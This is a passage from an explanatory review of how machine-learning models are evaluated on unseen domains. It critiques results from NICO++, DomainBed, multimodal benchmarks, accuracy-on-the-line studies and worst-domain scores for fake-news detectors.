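Going from two domains to four narrows these margins far more than going from ten to twenty. Adding photographs from the same domains would barely change them, because most of the variation is between domains. Across three random seeds, the accuracy of ordinary training on NICO++ had a standard deviation of only 0.10.

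But the four domains aren't a random sample. Zhang and colleagues chose the ten shared domains to cover nature, season, human surroundings and light, then chose four of them for variety. The domains also overlap, since most photographs taken on sand are taken outdoors. We don't know which population of image settings they represent, so the interval measures only how consistent the advantage is among these four domains, and the advantage may not hold for X-rays or sketches.

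The interval is also specific to one set of training domains. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained on sand, grass, water, rock, indoor and outdoor photographs and tested on autumn, winter, dark and dim ones. SWAD's average advantage was 0.93 points, half as large as before, with an interval of 0.2 to 1.6. On winter photographs, which were a target in both experiments, its advantage fell from 1.96 to 0.80 points. SWAD also had the highest average of the 15 methods in the first experiment, and the top result in a large comparison tends to be partly due to luck.

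EoA's advantage is better established. In three experiments covering eight domains, it beat ordinary training on all twelve targets, by 1.15 to 2.56 points, and testing on a single target could not have shown this consistency.

Predicting a model's accuracy on a new domain is much harder than telling which of two methods is better. Under the same assumptions, the first four results for ordinary training give a 95% range of 65% to 90% for its accuracy on the next domain. In the third experiment, with rock, indoor, outdoor and dim photographs as targets, its accuracy on indoor photographs was 58%. The training domains had changed too, so this isn't a clean check of the range, but it suggests that four well-chosen targets can miss a kind of failure that a fifth would reveal.

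### What an average hides

In the first experiment, MMLD has nearly the same average accuracy as ordinary training (77.43% against 77.62%) but about half the standard deviation. Its worst accuracy is 76.25%, compared with 73.30% for ordinary training. Users who care about the worst case would prefer MMLD, but they couldn't tell that from the averages alone.

The standard deviation is a poor thing to aim for, though. MMLD's is low partly because its accuracy on sand is 4.5 points below that of ordinary training, and a model with 50% accuracy everywhere would have a standard deviation of zero. Some domains are also harder for any model. Measured as a shortfall from the network trained on target data, the worst result is 11.1 points for ordinary training (outdoor) and 10.0 for MMLD (sand), a much smaller difference than the raw accuracies suggest. In the second experiment MMLD was less accurate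 than ordinary training on three of the four targets, and its standard deviation was only slightly lower. Separate scores for every domain are more useful than any single summary of spread. (The published standard deviations are also about 13% too low, because they divide by the number of domains instead of one less, as the formula in the paper requires.)

*DGSAM* (2025) reports the standard deviation across test domains under leave-one-domain-out as a measure of robustness. Zhang and colleagues object that such a figure means little because a different model produces each score. Their own results support the objection, since ordinary training scored 73.3% on outdoor photographs in the first experiment and 77.4% in the third, where only the training domains differed.

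### Are diverse targets harder?

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that generalizing to diverse unseen domains is harder than generalizing to similar ones. Ordinary training averaged 77.6% on the varied targets of the first experiment and 79.1% in the second, where all the targets concerned season or light. Almost every other method they tested also scored lower on the varied targets.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of target diversity. A fixed model's accuracy on one target doesn't depend on which others it is tested on, so also testing it on sand can't lower its score on winter photographs. The averages differ because the targets and the training domains differ. The second set of targets was easier, since the network trained on target data scored 0.8 points higher there, which accounts for about half of the 1.5-point gap.

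Winter photographs and dark photographs are targets in both experiments. Ordinary training scored 80.0% on winter photographs in the first experiment and 79.5% in the second. On dark photographs it scored 76.3% and 78.1%, even though only the first experiment had dim photographs in its training data. The other methods' results don't independently confirm this, because all the methods used the same two sets of domains.

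A model's scores are likely to vary more across diverse targets than across similar ones. With ordinary training, the standard deviation was 3.05 on the diverse targets and 1.61 on the similar ones. This wider spread is a better reason to use diverse targets than the claim that they are harder.

### Pretraining and the revised leaderboards

Adding test domains doesn't help much if the network's pretraining has effectively covered them all. A network pretrained on ImageNet has learned from many labelled photographs, so photographs are hardly an unseen domain for it. To see how much this matters, Yu and colleagues compared fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole network to the source domains, with linear probing, which adjusts only the last layer and so relies more on the pretraining.

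| Test images | Pretraining | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS photographs | Images and labels | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| PACS sketches | Images and labels | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| Office-Home, average of four domains | Images and labels | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| Office-Home, average of four domains | Images only | 43.4% | 57.3% |

Fine-tuning helps a lot on sketches but not on photographs. In most cases, the more a test domain resembled ImageNet, the better linear probing did relative to fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that pretraining leaks information about the test domains. Another explanation they mention is that fine-tuning can damage features that were already good. Either way, the score on photographs reflects the pretraining more than anything the network learned from the source domains.

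One recommendation is to pretrain on unlabeled images or to skip pretraining entirely. Skipping it greatly reduces accuracy. In the first NICO++ experiment, the average for ordinary training was 77.6% with pretraining and 54.0% without it. Holding out more NICO++ domains doesn't remove the influence of pretraining, because all of them consist of photographs. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) keeps the pretraining but divides the test images into those that fit it well and those that fit it poorly, and evaluates each group separately.

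How serious the leak is depends on the purpose of the test. A buyer wants to know whether the finished model works, regardless of which stage of training made it work. A researcher who wants to know which method learns best from several source domains has to separate the effect of training on those domains from the effect of other stages.

Yu and colleagues then re-ranked ten methods under a revised protocol, and some ranks changed a great deal. RSC rose from seventh to second, while Fishr fell from third to eighth and SagNet from fourth to ninth. (Fishr and SagNet are designed to make a network less sensitive to differences between domains.) Yu and colleagues conclude that the old protocol risked ranking methods wrongly.

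The revised protocol changed several things at once. It used pretraining without labels and tried half as many settings for each method. Only DomainNet and NICO++ have enough domains to hold out two at a time, so PACS, VLCS and Office-Home still had one test domain per model. As a rough check, the next table gives each method's average advantage over ordinary training, in points, separately for the two groups of datasets.

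| Method | One test domain in both protocols: old | One test domain in both protocols: revised | One test domain, then two: old | One test domain, then two: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 2.77 | 2.73 | 4.15 | 4.05 |
| RSC | −0.57 | 2.13 | −0.70 | 2.15 |
| Fishr | 0.53 | −0.47 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| SagNet | 0.90 | −0.37 | 0.25 | −0.80 |

The changes are about as large where the number of test domains stayed the same as where it doubled, so most of the reordering probably comes from the pretraining or the new search for settings. MMD rose from tenth to fifth because its old average included a very poor and unstable result on DomainNet, and because Yu and colleagues changed the range of one of its settings after training had failed to make progress.

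They defend the new pretraining, which uses no labels, by comparing its rankings with those from networks trained from scratch. The rank correlation is 0.58, compared with 0.26 for the old pretraining. With only ten methods, a correlation must exceed about 0.65 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so this is weak support. SWAD came first on every leaderboard, which is stronger evidence for SWAD than the changes in ranking are for testing on more domains.

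### The cost of holding out more domains

The lower bound in *NICO++* implies that concept shift can be so severe that no method can do well on a target, and a test on such a target doesn't distinguish good methods from bad ones.

A low score alone doesn't show that a model couldn't do well on a target. A network given ordinary training scored 58% on indoor photographs, while one trained on data from all four targets scored 79% and one trained only on indoor photographs scored 84%. Noisy labels and unrecognisable objects therefore don't explain most of the failure. Test designers already have labels for every target, so they can usually train such a comparison model and report the gap between its accuracy and that of the model being tested, along with the accuracy itself. The comparison doesn't completely settle whether a model trained on the source data could do well, because a rule that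 works on the targets might still conflict with the source labels.

Holding out more domains also leaves fewer for training. Results from Yu and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much this lowers performance. On NICO++, fine-tuned networks averaged 76.1% when apparently trained on five domains and 75.5% when trained on three. On DomainNet, the figures were 41.5% and 40.8%. But the old leaderboard lists 77.5% for ordinary training on NICO++, also with one domain held out, so differences in experimental setup can matter more than the two missing domains.

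Additional training domains don't always help. *REVELIO* (2025) estimates how mentally demanding a task is for a person, and tests transfer to four unseen activities: a memory task, a driving application and two video games. Training on several domains was significantly better than training on the best single one in only one of eight comparisons, and significantly worse for driving. But developers usually don't know in advance which single source is best, so training on several still protects them against a bad choice.

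*Advancing the beneficial use of machine learning in health care and medicine* describes a way to avoid giving up training data. Researchers hold out each site in turn and, if the resulting models perform well, train a final model on data from all the sites. This is sensible when sites are scarce, but it leaves the final model untested on an unseen site. The paper recommends testing that model on separate datasets as they become available, preferably including some that differ in patients and practices.

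### When a target stops being unseen

*The true test dataset for a generalised task* warns that a test set of this kind is close to single-use. If developers train a model on Python, test it on Java, adjust it and test it on Java again, they gradually fit it to Java. Testing on several targets slows this down, for the same reason that it reduces the gain from oracle selection, but doesn't prevent it.

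More test images from the same domains help little, because a model can still score highest by suiting those particular domains. If we apply the test-set bound to four randomly drawn domains, the margin for the best of 1,000 candidate models is greater than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing about average accuracy on new domains.

The post's remedy is to keep several distinct test sets in reserve and use them sparingly. This conflicts with the need for many targets in each test. A team with ten domains could train on six, use two to compare methods and save two for a single final test. With only two domains in that test, the margin of error on an advantage like SWAD's would be about 7 points, far more than the advantage itself. If the team used all four domains not used for training in the final test, it would have to compare methods on the training domains alone.

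## What tests on many domains have found

Since 2020, researchers have trained well over 100,000 models to find out what improves performance on unseen domains. Most trained a new model for each target domain, so their results are better evidence about training methods than about how one model's accuracy varies across domains.

### Ordinary training as the baseline

Researchers used to test methods for unseen domains with different datasets, networks and rules for choosing settings, which made the results hard to compare. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a shared testbed called DomainBed, with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three rules for choosing settings. Under these common conditions, carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the best specialised methods on all seven datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method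 is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. DomainBed uses leave-one-domain-out, so the score on each domain comes from a different model.

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) summarises two later large comparisons. In 2021, Koh and colleagues released WILDS, ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice. The datasets include wildlife photographs from new camera locations, tissue slides from new hospitals, and satellite images from new regions and years. Each dataset has a fixed split, so the same model is tested on all the held-out data. The wildlife task holds out many cameras, but the final test on tissue slides uses only one hospital. Existing methods performed poorly under these shifts. In 2022, Wiles and colleagues found that pretraining and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images)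 often helped, but that the best method depended on the dataset and the shift.

In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks on 95 tasks from six datasets and chose all settings using source data. They too used leave-one-domain-out when there were several source domains. The table shows some of their accuracies, in percent, averaged over the held-out domains.

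| Method | Kitchen actions, video and sound | Actions by humans, animals and cartoons, video and sound | Motor faults | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.78 | 68.93 | 69.90 | 65.63 |
| MOOSA | 63.76 | 70.95 | 78.23 | 66.60 |
| MBCD | 64.87 | 70.17 | 69.14 | 62.34 |
| Training on target data | 71.05 | 92.81 | 99.87 | 75.22 |

MOOSA gives the network extra training tasks, such as reconstructing one kind of input from another. MBCD randomly drops inputs during training and makes the parts of the network learn from each other. MBCD was the best method on kitchen actions but the worst on motor faults, where it did slightly worse than ordinary training. Testing it only on kitchen actions could have led a researcher to recommend it for motor faults too.

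Dong and colleagues conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal gains. This seems too pessimistic about MOOSA. In the tests with several source domains, it beat ordinary training in 27 of 30 combinations of target and input type, and its advantage averaged 3.5 points across the ten combinations of dataset and input type. These comparisons aren't independent, because 24 of them use the same two collections of videos, and choosing the most consistent of eight methods after seeing the results makes it look better than it is. But EoA was also consistently better than ordinary training on NICO++. DomainBed's result is still a warning about unequal tuning, but it no longer seems right to say that nothing beats ordinary training.

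### Do gains on one shift carry over to others?

In a study of 26 algorithms, 168 source-target pairs and more than 100,000 models, Jeon and colleagues report that, roughly, a method that helps with one shift also helps with the rest. If so, we can learn a lot about other targets from a test on one.

They made most of their shifts from datasets with several recorded attributes for each image. In the simplest one, the label is a shape (square, ellipse or heart), and the shape's colour, its size and the background colour also vary. They altered the training data in three ways:

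- Spurious correlation: nearly all squares are red, nearly all ellipses yellow and nearly all hearts blue, with 1% exceptions.
- Low data drift: some colours are much rarer than others.
- Unseen data shift: some colours are missing.

Jeon and colleagues applied these alterations one at a time and in combination, using a different attribute for each alteration. This gave 33 training sets for each of five datasets. Three other datasets, of wildlife photographs, satellite images and tumour slides, already had natural shifts.

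If the input is the whole image, all three alterations produce covariate shifts. They leave P(Y|X) unchanged, because a red heart is still a heart. In the earlier study of 169 tabular pairs, by contrast, changes in P(Y|X) caused most of the lost accuracy. But for a network that looks only at colour, the first alteration is a concept shift. The chance that a red shape is a square falls from about 99% in training to a third in testing, and so does the network's accuracy.

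Accuracy was usually lower with two or three shifts than with one. Spurious correlation was the hardest single shift. Adding other shifts to it made almost no difference, probably because a network that relies on the wrong feature already has such low accuracy that it can't fall much further.

Methods that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with the others, even when they were designed for only one. However, the test images in these five datasets always contained the same even mixture of attributes, and only the training data varied. The result therefore shows that a method's benefits carry over from one flawed training set to another when a new network is trained on each, but not that a network that does well on one target will do well on the next.

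The three natural datasets are a harder test. The next table gives average accuracies in percent for methods that all use the same 18-layer network.

| Method | Controlled datasets, no pretraining | Natural datasets, no pretraining | Controlled datasets, pretrained | Natural datasets, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.4 | 53.9 | 81.5 | 61.6 |
| Augmentation, average of four methods | 69.8 | 51.2 | 83.7 | 68.3 |
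| PnD, which tries to remove spurious correlations | 68.2 | 50.0 | 77.7 | 60.3 |
| L2D, which learns its own augmentations | 66.4 | 52.7 | 82.6 | 68.2 |

Without pretraining, ten of the 16 methods beat ordinary training on the controlled datasets, but only one of those ten did so on the natural datasets, by half a point. With pretraining, six methods beat ordinary training on the controlled datasets (one of them barely), and all six beat it on the natural ones, by 5 to 9 points. The correlation between a method's two average accuracies is about 0.45 without pretraining and 0.65 with it. Controlled results therefore partly predict natural ones, but not well enough to replace tests on natural shifts. Taori and colleagues had already found in 2020 that robustness to artificial shifts doesn't guarantee robustness to natural ones.

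Jeon and colleagues also conclude that augmentation works best on both artificial and natural data. But without pretraining, all four augmentation methods did worse than ordinary training on the natural datasets, although for three the difference was only about 2 points, which could be due to chance.

In one part of the study, Jeon and colleagues tested the same vision-language models on all eight datasets. These models can classify images from written labels or instructions without further training. The larger version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, was 98% accurate at telling men from women in photographs of faces, 14% accurate on wildlife, and 50% accurate on tumour slides, which is no better than guessing. The datasets differ in their tasks as well as their images, and newer models may do much better, but a good score on faces would have been a poor guide to the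 rest. Rewording the instruction changed one model's accuracy on the coloured shapes by 37 percentage points.

The strength of a shift matters as well as its kind. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports accuracy on handwritten digits at eleven degrees of shift. In one set of results, networks given ordinary training were about 98% accurate at the three mildest degrees, then 93%, 70% and 40% at the next three, and 11% at the strongest, where guessing gives about 10%. A test at only the third degree would have made them look fully robust. Invariant risk minimization, a method that looks for features with a stable relation to the label, was 9 points less accurate than ordinary training at the mildest degree. It was 2 or 3 points more accurate at the four strongest degrees, but the margins of error there are larger than that difference. These accuracies are averages for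 the three best models of each algorithm, so a typical model may do worse.

### Accuracy on the line and its critics

Miller and colleagues found that source and target accuracy were strongly correlated across many models, a pattern called accuracy on the line. This is another reason to expect one test to be enough. The correlation appeared on variants of two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on satellite and wildlife images, but was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for the tumour slides. If it held everywhere, developers would need target data only to measure how much accuracy their best model loses.

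The usual definition allows for the fact that accuracy can't go above 100%. Let A_S(f) and A_T(f) be the accuracies of model f on source and target. Accuracy on the line holds if there are a positive number a and a small number ε such that, for every model f,

|Φ⁻¹(A_S(f)) − a·Φ⁻¹(A_T(f))| ≤ ε

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. It therefore gives more weight to differences near 100%.

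Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that accuracy on the line results from flaws in the benchmarks. Many researchers had taken it as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. The paper derives conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they checked showed accuracy on the line.

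Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* describes a model that learns to recognise cows by the grass around them. Suppose one classifier uses the animal itself and is 80% accurate on every domain. A second uses only the background, which matches the animal in 90% of source photographs. If the background still matches in 85% of photographs from a target domain, the second classifier is better on both source and target, and accuracy on the line holds. If it matches in only 60%, the first classifier is better on the target. A researcher who tests only on the 85% target will conclude that relying on backgrounds does no harm.

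Whether this makes a benchmark "misspecified" depends on its purpose. Testing whether a model relies on spurious features requires a target like the second one. But if most real targets resemble the first, a benchmark made only of reversals would make ordinary training look worse than it is. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend building benchmarks around natural interventions such as a pandemic, which would at least ensure that the reversals come from real events.

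Accuracy on the line can also hold for a whole target and fail for a large part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, look for such parts with a procedure called OODSelect:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same source domains, and measure their source accuracy.
2. Record which target examples each model classifies correctly.
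3. Search for a subset of the target, of a chosen size, on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with source accuracy.
4. Check the correlation with models that played no part in the search.

The table gives the largest subset found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, meaning that models that did better on the source domain tended to do worse on that subset.

| Target | Models | Target examples | Largest subset | Share of target |
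|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments about other groups of people | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS photographs from a new source | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife photographs from a new location | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
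| PACS sketches | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the whole target and −0.60 on a subset containing more than three quarters of it. This can happen when large gains on the remaining films outweigh losses on the subset. Suppose a target has 1,000 films, 770 of them in the subset. Model A gets 600 of the 770 right and 100 of the other 230, while model B gets 580 and 190. B is 7 points better overall (77% against 70%) but nearly 3 points worse on the subset.

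The subsets contain recognizable kinds of cases. Models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions (which affect the lining of the lungs) and on patients whose X-rays showed an enlarged central chest. In the wildlife data, the selected photographs included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the others looked more like the training photographs. The examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, which is some evidence that the procedure doesn't just collect mislabelled examples.

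It is less clear that spurious correlations explain the reversal, because concept shift would also make models that are more accurate on the source less accurate on part of the target. If two hospitals apply different standards for calling a film normal, a model that has learned the first hospital's standard more exactly will make more mistakes on the second hospital's films where the standards differ. The search also picks examples by how models performed on them. The check with separate models shows that the pattern isn't specific to the models used in the search, but not how common such cases would be among new patients. In the published abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the overall correlation "can be" an artifact of combining different kinds of examples, where the preprint has "is often".

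The tumour models are the only ones in the table that were tested on slides from two unseen hospitals. The reversal covers 27% of the slides from one hospital and 41% of those from the other, so testing at only one would have given a misleading idea of its extent at the other. These were research models tested on stored slides. Once a hospital uses a model for patient care, its accuracy can also change for other reasons, such as staff changing which cases they send to it.

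Noisy labels can reverse the relation even for a whole target. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows this with handwritten digits whose colour is linked to the label. When some training labels are wrong and the networks fit them exactly, networks with higher source accuracy tend to have lower target accuracy. The correlation is positive if the labels are clean or if training stops before the networks have memorised the wrong ones. The reversal also occurs in the paper's tests on satellite images, from a dataset on which Miller and colleagues had found a strong positive relation. Accuracy on the line therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the two domains, so a team can't assume it for a new model just because earlier models showed it.

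### Pretrained models on a wider set of targets

CLIP does well on many image collections without any training on them, but paintings and sketches are hardly unseen domains for it, because its pretraining data from the web contained pictures in most styles. Yu and colleagues describe the same kind of leakage for ImageNet. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this matters by sorting a web-scale collection into natural photographs and renditions such as drawings. When CLIP was trained on only one of these domains, its performance on the other fell to about the level of models trained on ImageNet. More data of the same kind evidently can't fully replace data from other domains.

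Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* that the domains within each standard benchmark are also quite close together, judging by how unfamiliar each is to a network trained on another. They therefore fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested that single model on 33 other datasets. The further a dataset was from ImageNet, the less fine-tuning helped, with a correlation of −0.76.

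The distance measure combines the images with the class names. Distance based on the images alone had a correlation of only −0.10, compared with −0.61 for the class names alone. So the results mainly show that fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet's categories helps less with very different categories. This isn't covariate shift or concept shift as usually defined, because the set of possible labels has changed.

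A second experiment mostly avoids this problem by using variants of ImageNet with the same kinds of category. Son and colleagues first made CLIP partly forget pictures in six styles, to imitate a model that had never seen them, and then fine-tuned it on ImageNet with several methods. Each column of figures in the table gives one model's accuracy in percent.

| Test images | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Wise-FT | MIRO | CLIP-DCA |
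|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (source) | 48.8 | 69.8 | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.1 |
| New photographs | 41.8 | 58.4 | 61.3 | 62.7 | 63.9 |
| Sketches | 30.7 | 34.7 | 40.0 | 35.7 | 42.2 |
| Photographs chosen to be hard | 18.2 | 15.0 | 9.4 | 7.3 | 22.9 |
| Art, toys and other renditions | 52.7 | 52.6 | 43.0 | 33.2 | 62.2 |

Wise-FT and MIRO both try to preserve what the model learned in pretraining. MIRO is better than ordinary fine-tuning on new photographs and sketches, but 8 points worse on hard photographs and 19 points worse on renditions. A test on only new photographs and sketches would therefore have favoured MIRO. These results are much stronger evidence that gains on one target don't generally carry over to others than the study by Jeon and colleagues provides, because the same trained model is tested on every target.

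CLIP-DCA, Son and colleagues' own method, is best in every row. It teaches the model to recognise image styles while keeping that information out of its final classification. CLIP-DCA had an advantage in this comparison because it also trained on 595,000 captioned images that the ordinary model didn't have. With the same extra data, ordinary fine-tuning scored 57.5% on renditions instead of 52.6%, and CLIP-DCA led by an average of 3.1 points across the 33 datasets.

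The forgetting was also only partial. On the collection that Son and colleagues tried to make the model forget, accuracy fell from 58% to 46% on sketches and from 81% to 73% on photographs. Average accuracy on the 33 other datasets fell as well. The methods might rank differently if tested on a model that had never seen these styles.

### Weak domains behind equal averages

*Where Detectors Fail* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors, which are programs that judge from text and images whether a news post is fake. Each detector is a single model, scored separately on each subject, such as health, politics or science. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

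| Dataset | Detector | Overall accuracy | Accuracy in its worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo21 | DAMMFND | 91.58 | 86.96 |
| Weibo21 | EGMD | 91.63 | 89.66 |
| Weibo21 | MMDFND | 88.65 | 75.00 |
| Weibo | FSRU | 92.65 | 74.44 |
| Weibo | MiMOE-FND | 90.45 | 87.72 |
| FineFake | DAMMFND | 85.79 | 76.36 |
| FineFake | EGMD | 87.33 | 84.07 |

The first two detectors have almost equal overall accuracy, but their scores on their worst domains differ by 2.7 points. Feng and colleagues treat this as a material difference in risk. The evidence for that difference is weak because some domains are very small. DAMMFND's worst domain on Weibo21 is military news, which has only 339 posts in the whole dataset. If a fifth of them were in the test set, the score would be based on about 68 posts and have a standard error of about 4 points.

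A worst-domain score is also biased downwards, because it is the lowest of several noisy numbers. If a detector had a true accuracy of 91.6% in all nine domains, and each domain had 68 test posts, its lowest observed score would average about 87%, which matches DAMMFND's worst-domain score. Researchers who report a worst-domain score should therefore include its margin of error and the number of test examples.

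The larger gaps are less likely to be due to chance. MMDFND's 75% on science is nearly three standard errors below its overall accuracy, again assuming that a fifth of the posts were used for testing. The two Weibo detectors show more clearly than the pair with equal averages that a high average can hide poor accuracy in one domain. FSRU is 2 points more accurate than MiMOE-FND overall but 13 points less accurate in its worst domain. Overall accuracy counts every post equally, so small domains hardly affect it. Science makes up 2.6% of Weibo21, so a detector could get every science post wrong and still be 97% accurate overall.

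These were domains the detectors had seen in training, so the results support separate scores for each domain but don't show how the detectors would do on a new subject. Performance can be worse on unseen domains. In *REVELIO*, the study of mental workload, classifiers trained on several activities gave well-calibrated probabilities for those activities but sometimes did far worse on an activity left out of training.

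Feng and colleagues blame much of the unevenness on the small domains' lack of training data. To test this, they built a more balanced version of Weibo21, in which the largest domain is 1.27 times the size of the smallest instead of 11 times. Differences in error rates between domains then fell by 38% for EGMD, their own detector, but hardly changed for DAMMFND. Rebalancing also changed the share of fake posts, from 65% to 24% in military news and from 39% to 20% in science. This is label shift, and there may be other shifts, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of domain size.

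Scoring each domain separately requires labels from all of them, which can be expensive. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) asked whether developers could at least predict which domains a model will do poorly on. They used tweets from 15 US cities, to be classified as offensive or not, and product reviews from 15 categories. They trained each classifier on one city or category and applied it to the others. A second model then predicted which of the classifier's answers were wrong, and they ranked the domains by the number of predicted errors.

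Large language models predicted errors best, but the rankings of domains often changed with the classifier and the domains tested. The rankings were more reliable when accuracy differed a lot between domains and when the predicted errors matched the classifier's real ones. Developers can't check either condition without labels from the new domains. The rankings may still help them decide where to collect labels first, as long as they also label some cases from the domains ranked as safe.
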